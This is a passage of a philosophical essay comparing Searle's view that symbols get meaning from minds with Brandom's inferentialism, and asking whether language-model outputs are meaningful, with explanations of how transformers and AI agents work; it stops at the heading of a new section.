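# Searle and Brandom on where linguistic meaning comes from, and whether language models can have it

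## What gives words meaning, and what a language model does with them

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. If you ask a chatbot for the capital of France, it will print "The capital of France is Paris". This answer is correct, and people find such answers useful, but philosophers disagree sharply about whether the program has said anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the claim in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues instead that a model can use words meaningfully because it draws on a language that already exists.

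Much of this debate is older than language models. It is about what gives any words their meaning, and two American philosophers, John Searle and Robert Brandom, have given opposed answers. Searle holds that symbols have only the meaning that minds give them, while Brandom holds that the content of a sentence is its role in inference.

### Three questions about one sentence

Asking whether the chatbot has "said something" raises three questions. Does the sentence on the screen mean anything? Does the model mean anything by it, as a person who utters a sentence usually does? Does the model understand it? For an adult speaker who is paying attention, the answer to all three is nearly always yes, so people seldom separate them in ordinary talk.

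Words can have a meaning even when whatever produces them doesn't mean anything by them or understand them. The words "No swimming" on a sign by a lake are meaningful. The council that put up the sign means something by them, but the sign doesn't, and it doesn't understand English. When a loudspeaker at a railway station plays a recorded announcement that the 9.15 is late, the sentence is meaningful and may be true, though the actor who recorded the phrases years ago knew nothing about tonight's train. If anyone means something by the announcement, it is the railway company. Understanding also comes in degrees. When a small child repeats "a stitch in time saves nine" after a grandmother, the proverb has its usual meaning, but the child may mean little by it beyond joining in, and understands some of the words without seeing the point.

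A speaker can also mean more than the sentence does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010), a resident of South Bend, Indiana, answers a question about the weather with "Well, South Bend is not exactly Hawaii". The sentence expresses only the trivial fact that one place is not the other, but the speaker means that South Bend's weather is worse.

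Something can look like a sentence without meaning anything. Grindrod discusses Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose track across a beach has the shape of "Nero played while Rome burned". The shape is an accident, and the ant has not used the sentence. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe an accident that does produce meaningful words. A page of a Shakespeare biography comes loose and flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it. Nobody intended the copy, but they judge that its words still refer to Shakespeare, because a causal chain connects them to an author who was writing about him. They therefore distinguish reference by words from reference by an agent, because a photocopier can produce words that refer without itself referring to anything. A language model falls between the two cases. It composes sentences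 that no one has written before, which a photocopier doesn't do, but its output depends systematically on what people have written, unlike the ant's track.

### Syntax, semantics and metasemantics

*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for combining and transforming them, regardless of what they mean. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical; the same words in reverse order are not even grammatical. *Semantics* is what symbols mean, or the study of that meaning. It is a semantic fact about English that "Paris" stands for a certain city on the Seine.

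*Metasemantics* is the study of what gives an expression its meaning. The philosopher David Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, used Pig Latin, the children's code, to explain how it differs from semantics. The fact that "ohsnay" means snow belongs to semantics, but the reason it means snow belongs to history or sociology. David Lewis had earlier made a similar distinction and warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics."

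Everyone in the debate about language models agrees on what "The capital of France is Paris" means in English. Something gives the sentence that meaning when a geography teacher writes it on the board, and the metasemantic dispute is over whether the same thing is present when a program prints it.

### Where theories have looked for the source of meaning

One tradition starts from the relation between words and the world. The *reference* of an expression is the thing it stands for, and the *truth conditions* of a sentence are the circumstances in which it is true. "Paris" refers to a city. "Is the capital of France" contributes a mathematical function that takes an object and returns true or false. As things stand, it returns true for Paris and false for everything else. An example from W. V. Quine shows that reference cannot be the whole of meaning. Suppose the animals with hearts are exactly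 the animals with kidneys. Then "All animals with hearts have hearts" and "All animals with hearts have kidneys" match in reference part for part, but someone may believe the first and have no opinion on the second. Most theorists in this tradition therefore add that a sentence expresses a proposition. These are all claims about semantics. For the metasemantics, many turn to Saul Kripke's account of names, in which somebody introduces a name for a thing and later speakers pick it up from earlier ones, so that today's uses of "Shakespeare" lead back to the poet. The account suits names better than words like "and", which nobody ever attached to an object. Its defenders also have to explain why "water", introduced in front of a pool, came to stand for that substance and not for liquid in general.

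The most popular theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give a large part to states of mind. Paul Grice held that sentences mean what they do because of what speakers mean by them, and that what a speaker means depends on a *communicative intention*. A woman who tells a man on a crowded bus "This is my stop" means that it is her stop if she intends

1. that he come to believe it,
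2. that he recognise this intention, and
3. that he come to believe it because he recognises the intention.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton gives the contrasting case of someone who blurts out "Fire!" from a nervous tic, which may empty a theatre even though, on Grice's analysis, the person meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on intentions even for the literal meaning of words. In their example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people will agree that what she said is false, and they hold that only her intention can explain why. But Grice's conditions do not fit some speakers. People who confess mean what they say even when the hearer already believes it, and Leighton gives the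 example of a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie, long before anyone could credit the child with intentions about the recognition of intentions. Searle, too, starts from the mind, and in his best-known argument he imagines a man in a room who follows rules for Chinese characters without understanding Chinese.

A different approach, which philosophers associate with the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, holds that a word's meaning depends on the rules that govern how people use it. Paul Horwich takes these rules to be regularities in what speakers actually do. For example, an English speaker is disposed to accept "that is red" when having the sort of visual experience that red surfaces normally produce. Brandom takes them to be norms, a community's standards for when it is correct to say something. Leighton's treatment of the Paris sentence shows how a theorist of use might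 begin. Whoever accepts the sentence may conclude that Paris is in France, but not that the capital is Lyon. A theory like Brandom's must then explain how such norms add up to a meaning and where they come from.

The approaches overlap. Kripke's chain of speakers seems to require minds, because each speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did. Recent writers disagree about whether a language model can meet that condition, or needs to. Millière and Buckner note that a theorist's view of what gives words meaning largely determines which evidence about a model they will count as relevant. A discovery about the model's internal states may matter a great deal to someone who thinks meaning is a pattern of internal relations, but hardly at all to someone who thinks a name needs only the right history.

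### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training sets these weights automatically, through a very large number of small adjustments.

Text enters the network as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network replaces each token with a *vector*, a list of numbers that one can picture as a position in a space of many dimensions. This approach is based on the hypothesis that a word's distribution across texts can represent its meaning. In the early versions that Grindrod describes, each number in the vector for "dog" recorded how often the word occurred near some other word, such as "bark", so words that occurred near similar sets of words were close together in the space. Later systems learn the numbers during training.

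If each word has a single vector, "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a business that lends money. The *transformer*, now the dominant design, addresses this with *attention*. For each token, the network scores the relevance of other tokens in the passage, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and builds a new vector as the weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can then include information from "class". The network repeats this in each layer.

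The last step is *next-token prediction*, in which the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The capital of France is", and the network gives "Paris" a score of 5, "Lyon" 2 and "Rome" 1. To turn these scores into probabilities, it raises the number *e* to each score, which yields about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each result by their total, 158.5. "Paris" gets 0.936, "Lyon" 0.047 and "Rome" 0.017. If the training text continues with "Paris", the error is the negative logarithm of the probability of "Paris", −ln 0.936, or about 0.07. If the network had given each city a probability of one third, the error would have been 1.10. Training adjusts the weights to lower the error over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. To write, the program picks a token using these probabilities,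 adds it to the input and runs the network again.

Training measures error by comparing the network's prediction with the next token of a text, not with facts about France. If the text had said "Lyon", the same procedure would have raised the score of "Lyon". Sceptics emphasise this point. Millière and Buckner reply that the finished system may do more than predict tokens, since a network may acquire other abilities because they help it to predict. They call it the redescription fallacy to infer otherwise from the training objective. One of their examples is grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that merely followed the nearest noun would prefer "is" to "are", but experiments of this type find that modern models are sensitive to sentence structure. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, its subject-verb agreement got worse.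 This is good evidence that such networks learn syntax, but it doesn't settle anything about semantics.

Prediction alone makes a poor assistant. A model fresh from this stage, given "What is the capital of France?", may well continue with four more quiz questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests with suitable replies, and then on human preferences: people rank alternative replies to the same request, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more probable. (Whether this amounts to a kind of sanction, like the corrections speakers give one another, matters to anyone who traces meaning to social norms.)

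For some tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, a program can check a model's answers. The model makes many attempts, the program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Checking by program also changes the standard, since code that crashes fails however closely it resembles what a good programmer would have written.

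### From text-only models to agents

Much of the philosophical literature considers *text-only models*, which are trained only on text and take only text as input. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for instance, argue that because models are trained on "purely textual data", they have no information about the things words refer to. Lederman and Mahowald also focus on text-based models, though they expect much of their argument to extend to models that handle images.

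The leading systems of late 2026 no longer fit this description. Claude Opus 5 accepts both images and text, up to a million tokens at a time, and returns text, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Its maker, Anthropic, reported in June 2026 that a related model, Claude Fable 5, had played the video game Pokémon FireRed from start to finish using only raw screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. Such systems also use tools. A surrounding program treats output in a certain format as a command, such as a web search or a change to a file, then carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but it can store information in much the same way, by writing notes to a file and reading them later. Fable 5 played the card game Slay the Spire better with such notes, and it gained three times as much from them as an earlier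 model did.

Models can also complete increasingly long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In the original measurements, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America reports that the update, which adds much longer tasks, finds some capabilities still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Anthropic's Mythos 5 worked largely by itself for over a week on a genomics problem, assembling data on cells from 138 animal species and training its own model on them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest versions took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into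 a form a computer can check. People in the field call systems that pursue a task through many steps *agents*. In philosophy, the word usually implies beliefs and intentions, but it need not here.

How much any of this bears on meaning depends on the theory. The argument that models lack meaning because they receive only text does not apply, as it stands, to a system that takes in photographs, though its defenders may reply that a photograph also reaches the network as a list of numbers. A week of independent research bears more directly than pictures do on the argument that models lack intentions, because being able to see pictures does not obviously give a model intentions. For theorists who explain meaning by use, the tools may matter most, because they let a model's sentences lead to actions as well as to more sentences.

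## Searle: symbols have only the meaning that minds give them

John Searle (1932–2025), who taught philosophy at Berkeley, is best known for the Chinese room argument, which holds that running a program is not enough for a computer to understand language. The argument rests on his view of how speakers give words meaning, which he developed in *Speech Acts* (1969) and *Intentionality* (1983).

### How a noise comes to mean something

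*Speech Acts* starts from Grice's idea that what a speaker means depends on what they intend a hearer to believe. Searle thought this account was too broad. He imagines an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War. The soldier wants them to think he is a German officer, but the only German he remembers is a line of Goethe's about the land where the lemon trees bloom. He recites it and hopes they will recognise what he wants them to believe. He more or less meets Grice's conditions for meaning "I am a German officer", but Searle denies that he means this by the line. For Searle, the intention has to work through the rules of the language. Those rules also determine what a speaker commits to when they promise or assert something. Promising means undertaking an obligation, and asserting something means vouching for its truth.

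In *Intentionality*, Searle argues that words get their power to represent from mental states. A belief or a desire has *intentionality*, meaning that it is about something, and *conditions of satisfaction*, meaning what must be the case for the belief to be true or the desire fulfilled. My belief that it is raining is true only if it is raining, and my desire for tea is fulfilled only if I get tea. If it isn't raining, my belief is wrong and should change, but if I have no tea, my desire isn't wrong, and the world has to change to fulfill it.

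Suppose Anna sees rain and says "It's raining" to her brother. Her belief has a condition of satisfaction, which is that it is raining. She also intends to make a certain noise, and that intention succeeds if she makes it. The noise becomes an assertion because she further intends it to have the same condition of satisfaction as her belief, so it is true if it is raining and false if it isn't. A Spanish speaker who repeats "It's raining" to practise the vowels intends only to make the noise, so he isn't wrong if the sky is clear. If Anna says it on a dry day to keep her brother at home, she is lying, but what she says is false because she still intends the noise to have rain as its condition. "Shut the window" works in the same way, except that the condition comes from a desire.

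By 1983, Searle had separated meaning from communication. Anna communicates if she also intends her brother to recognise what she is doing, but she could mean the same thing when writing in a diary. This view departs from Grice and from Searle's own earlier book. It explains how a suspect can mean a confession that the detective already believes, since the suspect still gives the words their condition of satisfaction.

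Anna's belief is about the rain whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle calls such intentionality *original*, or intrinsic, and that of her words *derived*. Conventions let English speakers reuse the same words for the same purpose, so a sentence in a phrase book has a meaning before anyone says it, but that meaning is still derived. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye's appeal to speakers' intentions is a similar view.) People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) takes this for a metaphor that comes naturally because tools extend our purposes. He asks the reader to consider what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs, which could be true or false, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational.

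On Searle's account, "The capital of France is Paris" has a meaning when it appears on a chatbot's screen because English speakers have given it one. This leaves open whether the program means anything by the sentence or understands it. Both require original intentionality, and Searle uses the Chinese room to argue that no program supplies it.

### The man in the room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program could answer "no", though the story doesn't say so, because it had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle uses the term *strong AI* for the general claim that a computer with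 the right program thereby has a mind. He doesn't object to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, but he argues against strong AI with a thought experiment.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. The rules pick out the symbols by shape alone.
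3. He receives a third batch, with more rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back in response to what shapes.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch the script, the second the story and the third the questions. The rules are the program, and what he hands back are the answers.
5. The rules become so good, and he so practised, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
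6. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

To an outside observer, Searle's answers in Chinese are as good as his answers in English. But he knows that "hamburger" stands for hamburgers, while all he knows about the Chinese symbols is which ones go with which. He is running the program without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program is not enough for understanding. The Turing test credits a machine with intelligence if its conversation passes for a person's, but by this argument a machine could pass without understanding the conversation. Some critics object that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agrees, and says that he understands French better than German but doesn't understand Chinese at all.

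Searle's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. He denies that running a program is enough for thinking, but he accepts that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. Whether some other material could think is, in his view, an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could run on something other than chlorophyll. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) adds that nobody expects a computer simulation of digestion to digest a pizza. This comparison settles less than he supposes, because a chess program makes real chess moves, and the dispute is about whether understanding is more like digestion or more like chess.

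### Three premises and what the room does for them

In 1984 Searle put the argument into numbered steps, and he later called the premises axioms:

1. Programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

"Formal" means that the program processes symbols by their shape, or by whatever corresponds to shape in a circuit. Searle intends the premise about minds to be obvious. When I think about an election, for example, my words are about the election.

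The room supports the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The man has all the syntax, including the symbols, the rules and the whole program, but none of the symbols means anything to him. If Searle has described the case correctly, this one example is enough to show that syntax doesn't guarantee semantics. But Searle also says that the premise is true by definition "at one level", and he takes it for a logical truth. These two defences are in tension, because the room is only an illustration if the premise is true by definition. If the premise needs the room as evidence, anyone who interprets the story differently can dispute it.

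His argument for the stronger status is that symbols fit any number of interpretations. Suppose the man gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking through the window takes them for stock-market predictions. Searle asks which semantics the system is giving off now. Computer scientists have replied that symbols are harder to reinterpret than he suggests. To read a page of a Chinese novel as a market forecast, one would need a scheme of interpretation about as long as the page, and the scheme would have to grow with every new line. This reply shows that some interpretations are far simpler than others, which limits the ones people could ever learn to use, but it doesn't show that the symbols have a meaning of their own.

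Searle also moves quickly from a claim about understanding to a claim about meaning. The story shows, at most, that the man doesn't understand Chinese. The slips he hands out do have a meaning, since Chinese speakers outside can read them. So when Searle calls the symbols in a computer "quite meaningless", he can only be denying that they have original intentionality.

### The system, the robot and the dark room

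According to the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, including him, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and work outdoors. The man now contains the whole system and still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. If someone insists that a subsystem inside the man understands, Searle wants a reason other than the good answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He adds that the man's stomach also turns inputs into outputs in a way one could describe as a program, and nobody thinks the stomach understands anything.

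Having the whole system inside him is weak evidence that the man would understand Chinese if the system did. Several critics have made this point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* collects their versions. Jack Copeland points to the parts of the brain that solve the equations needed for catching a cricket ball, even in people who could not solve them at a desk. David Cole asks what happens if the people outside ask personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The man's memories and opinions have no influence on the answers, so if anybody is speaking Chinese, it is someone else, whom Cole and others call a virtual mind. They have not shown that a virtual mind exists, but the man's failure to understand Chinese is poor evidence that it doesn't, and the story provides no other evidence.

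According to the *robot reply*, a computer confined to a room can't know what a hamburger is, but one with a camera, arms and legs might connect its symbols with things. Searle remarks that this already abandons the claim that the program is enough. He then imagines himself in the computer's place inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he knows neither fact and still only matches shapes. Jerry Fodor answered that this shows only that a man with a rulebook is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and a hamburger, not that every link would be wrong. Anyone who accepts Kripke's account of names will sympathise with Fodor, since on that account "Shakespeare" refers to the poet through a history that few speakers could describe. Searle has never accepted that meaning could depend in this way on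 connections the speaker is unaware of, so his answer to the robot reply will mainly persuade those who already agree with him about that.

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, challenge Searle's premise about syntax. They agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but deny that he is entitled to generalise from it. They offer a parallel argument: electricity and magnetism are forces; the essential property of light is luminance; forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance; so electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. The supporting example is a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory he is making electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black. The argument would have sounded good in the 1860s, but its conclusion is false. The man's waves are of the same kind as light,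 but he moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them. Someone who looks into the Chinese room and finds no meaning there may be making the same mistake, and to assume otherwise, they say, begs the question against classical AI.

Searle replies that the cases differ. Electromagnetic radiation physically causes or constitutes light, so research could discover the connection. Symbols, considered as symbols, have no physical powers. They only bring about the next step of the program, and science has nothing more to discover about 0s and 1s. The parallel may hold if the Churchlands mean the physics of the machine, but according to strong AI, the physics is irrelevant.

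This is his best reply to anyone, and it refutes the view that a program, as an abstract object, could produce a mind, though it is less clear who holds that view. As Daniel Dennett has pointed out, a program on a shelf does nothing, and a machine running it is what might understand. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The Churchlands' example of the magnet in the dark shows that when people with no worked-out theory of meaning fail to find any in the room, their failure can't establish that syntax could never amount to semantics. The example doesn't prove that syntax can, and the Churchlands don't say it does.

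### Consciousness, and who says it is a computer

Searle later added two claims that change the argument. One is the *connection principle*, which he defends in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). It holds that a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. Searle starts from the fact that we think of things under one aspect rather than another. A man who has never heard of H₂O may want water without wanting H₂O, though they are the same stuff. Searle thinks that no facts about the man's behaviour or neurons, described from outside, determine which of the two he wants, because the difference exists only from his point of view. But while a desire is unconscious, it consists of nothing except neurons, so it can have an aspect only because it is able to produce a conscious thought that has one. On this view, I still believe that Paris is the capital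 of France while I am asleep, because I could bring the belief to mind. But the rules of grammar and vision that many cognitive scientists place in the brain have no original intentionality, because nobody could ever become conscious of them.

If the connection principle is right, no computation is about anything without at least the possibility of consciousness. The Chinese room argument is quite different. Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, complains that in 2010 Searle described that argument as being about consciousness, although the 1980 paper never mentions the subject. The paper does mention it in passing, but the complaint is sound because nothing in the original reasoning depends on it. Dennett suspects Searle of confusing having states with content and being aware of that content. Someone who accepts the connection principle won't think this is a confusion,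 but the principle needs its own defence, which the Chinese room argument can't provide.

Searle's other claim is that syntax depends on an observer. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) argues that 0s and 1s are not part of physics. A voltage counts as a 1 because someone has decided to treat it as one, and cogs, water pipes or trained pigeons could serve equally well. Something is therefore a computer only relative to an observer, just as an object is a chair only because someone uses it or thinks of it as one. On the standard definition, he says, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the structure of the program. Ned Block, Chalmers and others object that the wall isn't running WordStar, because a computer running it would have done something different and predictable if someone had pressed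 another key, and this isn't true of the wall. Searle grants that a stricter definition might exclude walls, but he thinks it still wouldn't make syntax a physical feature like mass.

Searle admits that when he made the Chinese room argument in 1980, he assumed that a computer has a syntax, and that this was a mistake. In The New York Review of Books, he presents his newer claim, that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, as distinct from the old argument that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, but "a natural extension of it". He is right as far as strong AI goes. If programs exist only for observers and minds don't, a program can't be what makes something a mind, and this argument hardly needs the Chinese room.

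For actual machines the extension is awkward. In the room the man stands in for the computer because they do the same thing. According to Searle's later account they don't: the man consciously follows rules, which explains what he does, while the computer "is not literally following any rules at all". It behaves as if it did. One could conclude that the computer has even less than the man. But take away the observer and what remains is a physical system with an intricate causal organisation, about which the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics is silent. One can describe a toaster as a device that rewrites light squares as dark ones, and yet, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "there is no philosophical problem about getting from syntax to breakfast". The question for a computer becomes whether its causal organisation could give its states a content, and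 Searle's numbered argument doesn't address that. (William Rapaport takes another way out and holds that the right sort of syntax is all the semantics there is.)

Jaroslav Peregrin's objection is more basic. In *Do Computers "Have Syntax, But No Semantics"?* (2021), he argues that the slogan's meaning is too unclear for it to be of much use in disputes about artificial intelligence. Logicians use "syntax" and "semantics" in a definite way when they describe a language. They first specify which strings of symbols are well formed and how to get from one to another, and then separately specify what the strings stand for. A computer is not a language, so it has neither a syntax nor a semantics in this sense.

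The contrast between syntax and semantics becomes less clear when we try to say what it means for a machine to "have syntax". If it means that someone could describe the machine's states by formal rules, then Searle's wall has syntax too. If it means following rules, then by Searle's own later account no computer has syntax. If it means producing well-formed sentences, then a chatbot has syntax, but its sentences are English sentences with English meanings, so in that everyday sense it has semantics too. The slogan does have a definite meaning if we read it as the claim that things in a computer are about something only because users treat them that way. But that is a substantial thesis about original intentionality, not a logical truth about the words "syntax" and "semantics", and Searle has to use his theory of the mind to argue for it.

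### A network that wrote its own rules

Schank's group wrote their script by hand, but a language model's hundreds of billions of weights come from training, which raises the question of whether the Chinese room argument still applies. Searle was sure that it did. In 1990, when neural networks were small and new, he responded to them with the *Chinese gym*, a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit in the network. None of them knows Chinese, and the hall as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean. He added that one man could do all their work in sequence, because a serial machine can compute anything a parallel one can.

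Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron in a brain understands English either. They calculate that the gym would need 10¹⁴ people to model a brain, the populations of more than ten thousand earths, and they believe that such a gym would probably think if anyone could assemble it. More important, they deny that a network manipulates symbols by rules. They say it transforms one list of numbers into another, and that handling symbols is only one of the skills it may learn.

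That difference is real, but Searle's argument still applies to a language model. Using the model's weights and a table of tokens, the man in the room could work through the network's arithmetic by hand and pick each Chinese token with dice. For a model with a hundred billion weights, each token would take him over six thousand years at one multiplication or addition a second, and he would know no more Chinese at the end than before. Searle said in 1980 that the point holds for "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer", and the man understands no more if his instructions came from a training run than if a programmer wrote them.

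Kim argued in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026) that the story of the room persuades because of two assumptions about how the machine works. The first is that its rules are fixed and hand-written and its symbols unconnected, so that "mountain" and "river" have nothing to do with each other. The second is that the system has no access to what it is processing. Kim thinks neither assumption is true of today's models.

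Against the first part Kim cites experiments on what models represent. A model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, with no picture of the board, developed an internal representation that mirrors its eight-by-eight layout. Llama-2, trained on text, represents the geographic coordinates of places, and when researchers altered the neurons involved, its spatial reasoning changed accordingly. Kim puts the general idea in a formula:

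R_Z(f(a), f(b)) ≈ R_W(a, b)

Here *a* and *b* are things in the world, *f* maps each to its representation in the model, and the two *R*s measure how closely related a pair is, one in the model and one in the world. If Paris is nearer to Lyon than to Tokyo, then, roughly, its representation should be nearer to Lyon's than to Tokyo's.

The evidence against the second part is weaker. Researchers added the pattern for a concept such as "telescopes" to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The best model named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials under the best settings, far more often than when the added pattern was random. Another study, of 21 open models, found no sign that they had privileged knowledge of their own word probabilities.

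Kim says that none of this refutes Searle and that the formal structure of the argument may survive. I agree, though "the picture has changed" is less of a concession than it sounds.

The first part of the picture was not quite accurate even in 1980. Schank's script related ordering to eating and eating to paying, and Searle's man had it in front of him as his first batch of symbols. In today's models the relations are learned and far richer, and in some cases they have been shown to help produce the answers. The man would still not notice them. If he were running the Othello model, the layout of the board would be somewhere in his piles of paper, but he would see only more arithmetic. So the findings carry considerable weight, but only for someone who looks at the whole system rather than the man alone. They give the systems reply an account, which it lacked in 1980, of what the system has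 that the man doesn't. They also count against the comparison with the wall, because altering the model's neurons changes its answers predictably, whether or not anyone is interpreting them.

They don't yet show that the model's states are about Paris or about an Othello board. A structure can match another without being about it, and so far researchers supply Kim's *f*, which pairs cities with representations. Wright goes further than Kim and holds that a model's map of word meanings already refutes the charge of "no semantics", and that the case is stronger once the model can recognise an apple through a camera. But Searle's answer to the robot reply already covers systems with cameras, so adding one makes his answer neither weaker nor stronger.

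A defender of Searle can also fall back on the connection principle and say that no amount of structure is enough for meaning without the possibility of consciousness. Kim points out that the claim is then about consciousness, and that imagining a conscious man cannot show whether a trained network could be conscious.

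## Brandom: the content of a sentence is its role in inference

Searle explains what Anna means by "It's raining" by appealing to her belief about the rain. Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that her belief needs explaining as much as her words do, and that believing and asserting can only be understood together. He starts from how people use sentences to give and ask for reasons. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, which summarises his book *Making It Explicit* (1994), he identifies the content of a claim with its *inferential role*, which consists of what the claim follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. *Inferentialism* is the view that an expression gets its meaning from such a role.

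### The parrot and the wand

Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it never makes a mistake. The parrot and a person who says "That's red" both sort things by colour, much as a thermostat sorts temperatures and a lump of iron sorts its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom takes his account of the difference between them from Wilfrid Sellars, an earlier Pittsburgh philosopher. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as a reason for saying "That's coloured", or as ruling out "That's green", whereas a person who has the concept can tell good inferences of this kind from bad ones. Brandom thinks this is a better answer than saying that the person is aware of what the words mean, which he finds uninformative. Telling good inferences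 from bad is a practical skill that someone may have without being able to state a single rule.

The parrot presumably sees the colour, perhaps more vividly than we do. In Brandom's terms it has *sentience*, the capacity for conscious awareness, but lacks *sapience*, the capacity for concepts and reasons.

Searle could say instead that the parrot doesn't intend its squawk to be true only if the thing is red, so the example doesn't decide between him and Brandom. A later example is harder for Searle. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) imagines a wand whose light goes on whenever it points at something "grivey". Loudspeakers, doorknobs and cats turn out to be grivey, while microphones, windowshades and dogs do not. The woman holding the wand is conscious, speaks English and can intend whatever people can intend. She could apply the word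 without ever making a mistake and still not know what she had said about a cat by calling it grivey. Searle can reply that she has no belief about griveyness to express, only a belief that the light came on. But then he has to say what having such a belief would require. Brandom answers that she would have to know what follows from a thing's being grivey.

Sellars distinguishes *labelling* from *describing*. Suppose someone is clearing out an attic full of boxes with red, yellow and green stickers. From a red sticker, they learn only that the box has something in common with the other red ones, so the stickers are just labels. Once the owner explains that the red boxes go to the dump, the green ones stay and the yellow ones need sorting, the stickers describe the boxes, because the person can now infer from a sticker what should happen to the box.

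A reliable parrot is still useful. From its squawk we may conclude that something red is nearby, as we might from a photocell. But when John says "The traffic light is red", we can take over what he said and reason from it ourselves, for instance to the conclusion that cars on that road ought to stop. (We may also conclude that John can see the light. That follows from his saying it, though, and not from what he said, because the light could be red while John was asleep.)

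On this account, nobody could have just one concept, since having the concept "red" requires having other concepts to infer to and from. The account also explains why understanding comes in degrees. Brandom says a metallurgist understands "tellurium" better than he does, because she knows more about what follows from calling something tellurium and what would justify it.

The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett supplied the general pattern that every expression has circumstances in which it is right to use it, and consequences of using it. He modelled this on the logician Gerhard Gentzen's treatment of words like "and". One rule allows a speaker who accepts *p* and accepts *q* to accept "*p* and *q*"; another allows a speaker who accepts "*p* and *q*" to accept each part. Ordinary words also have both circumstances and consequences of use. Someone who knows that soldiers who are AWOL are liable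 to arrest, but not what a soldier must do to be AWOL, is missing the circumstances, while the woman with the wand is missing the consequences.

The distinction also counts against theories that equate the meaning of a sentence with the conditions for asserting it. Brandom compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". We could use "foresee" so that anyone in a position to say one is in a position to say the other, but the sentences would still differ in content. "If I will write the book, then I will write the book" must be true, while "If I foresee that I will write the book, then I will write the book" may be false, because I could be hit by a bus before I write it.

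### From rain to wet streets

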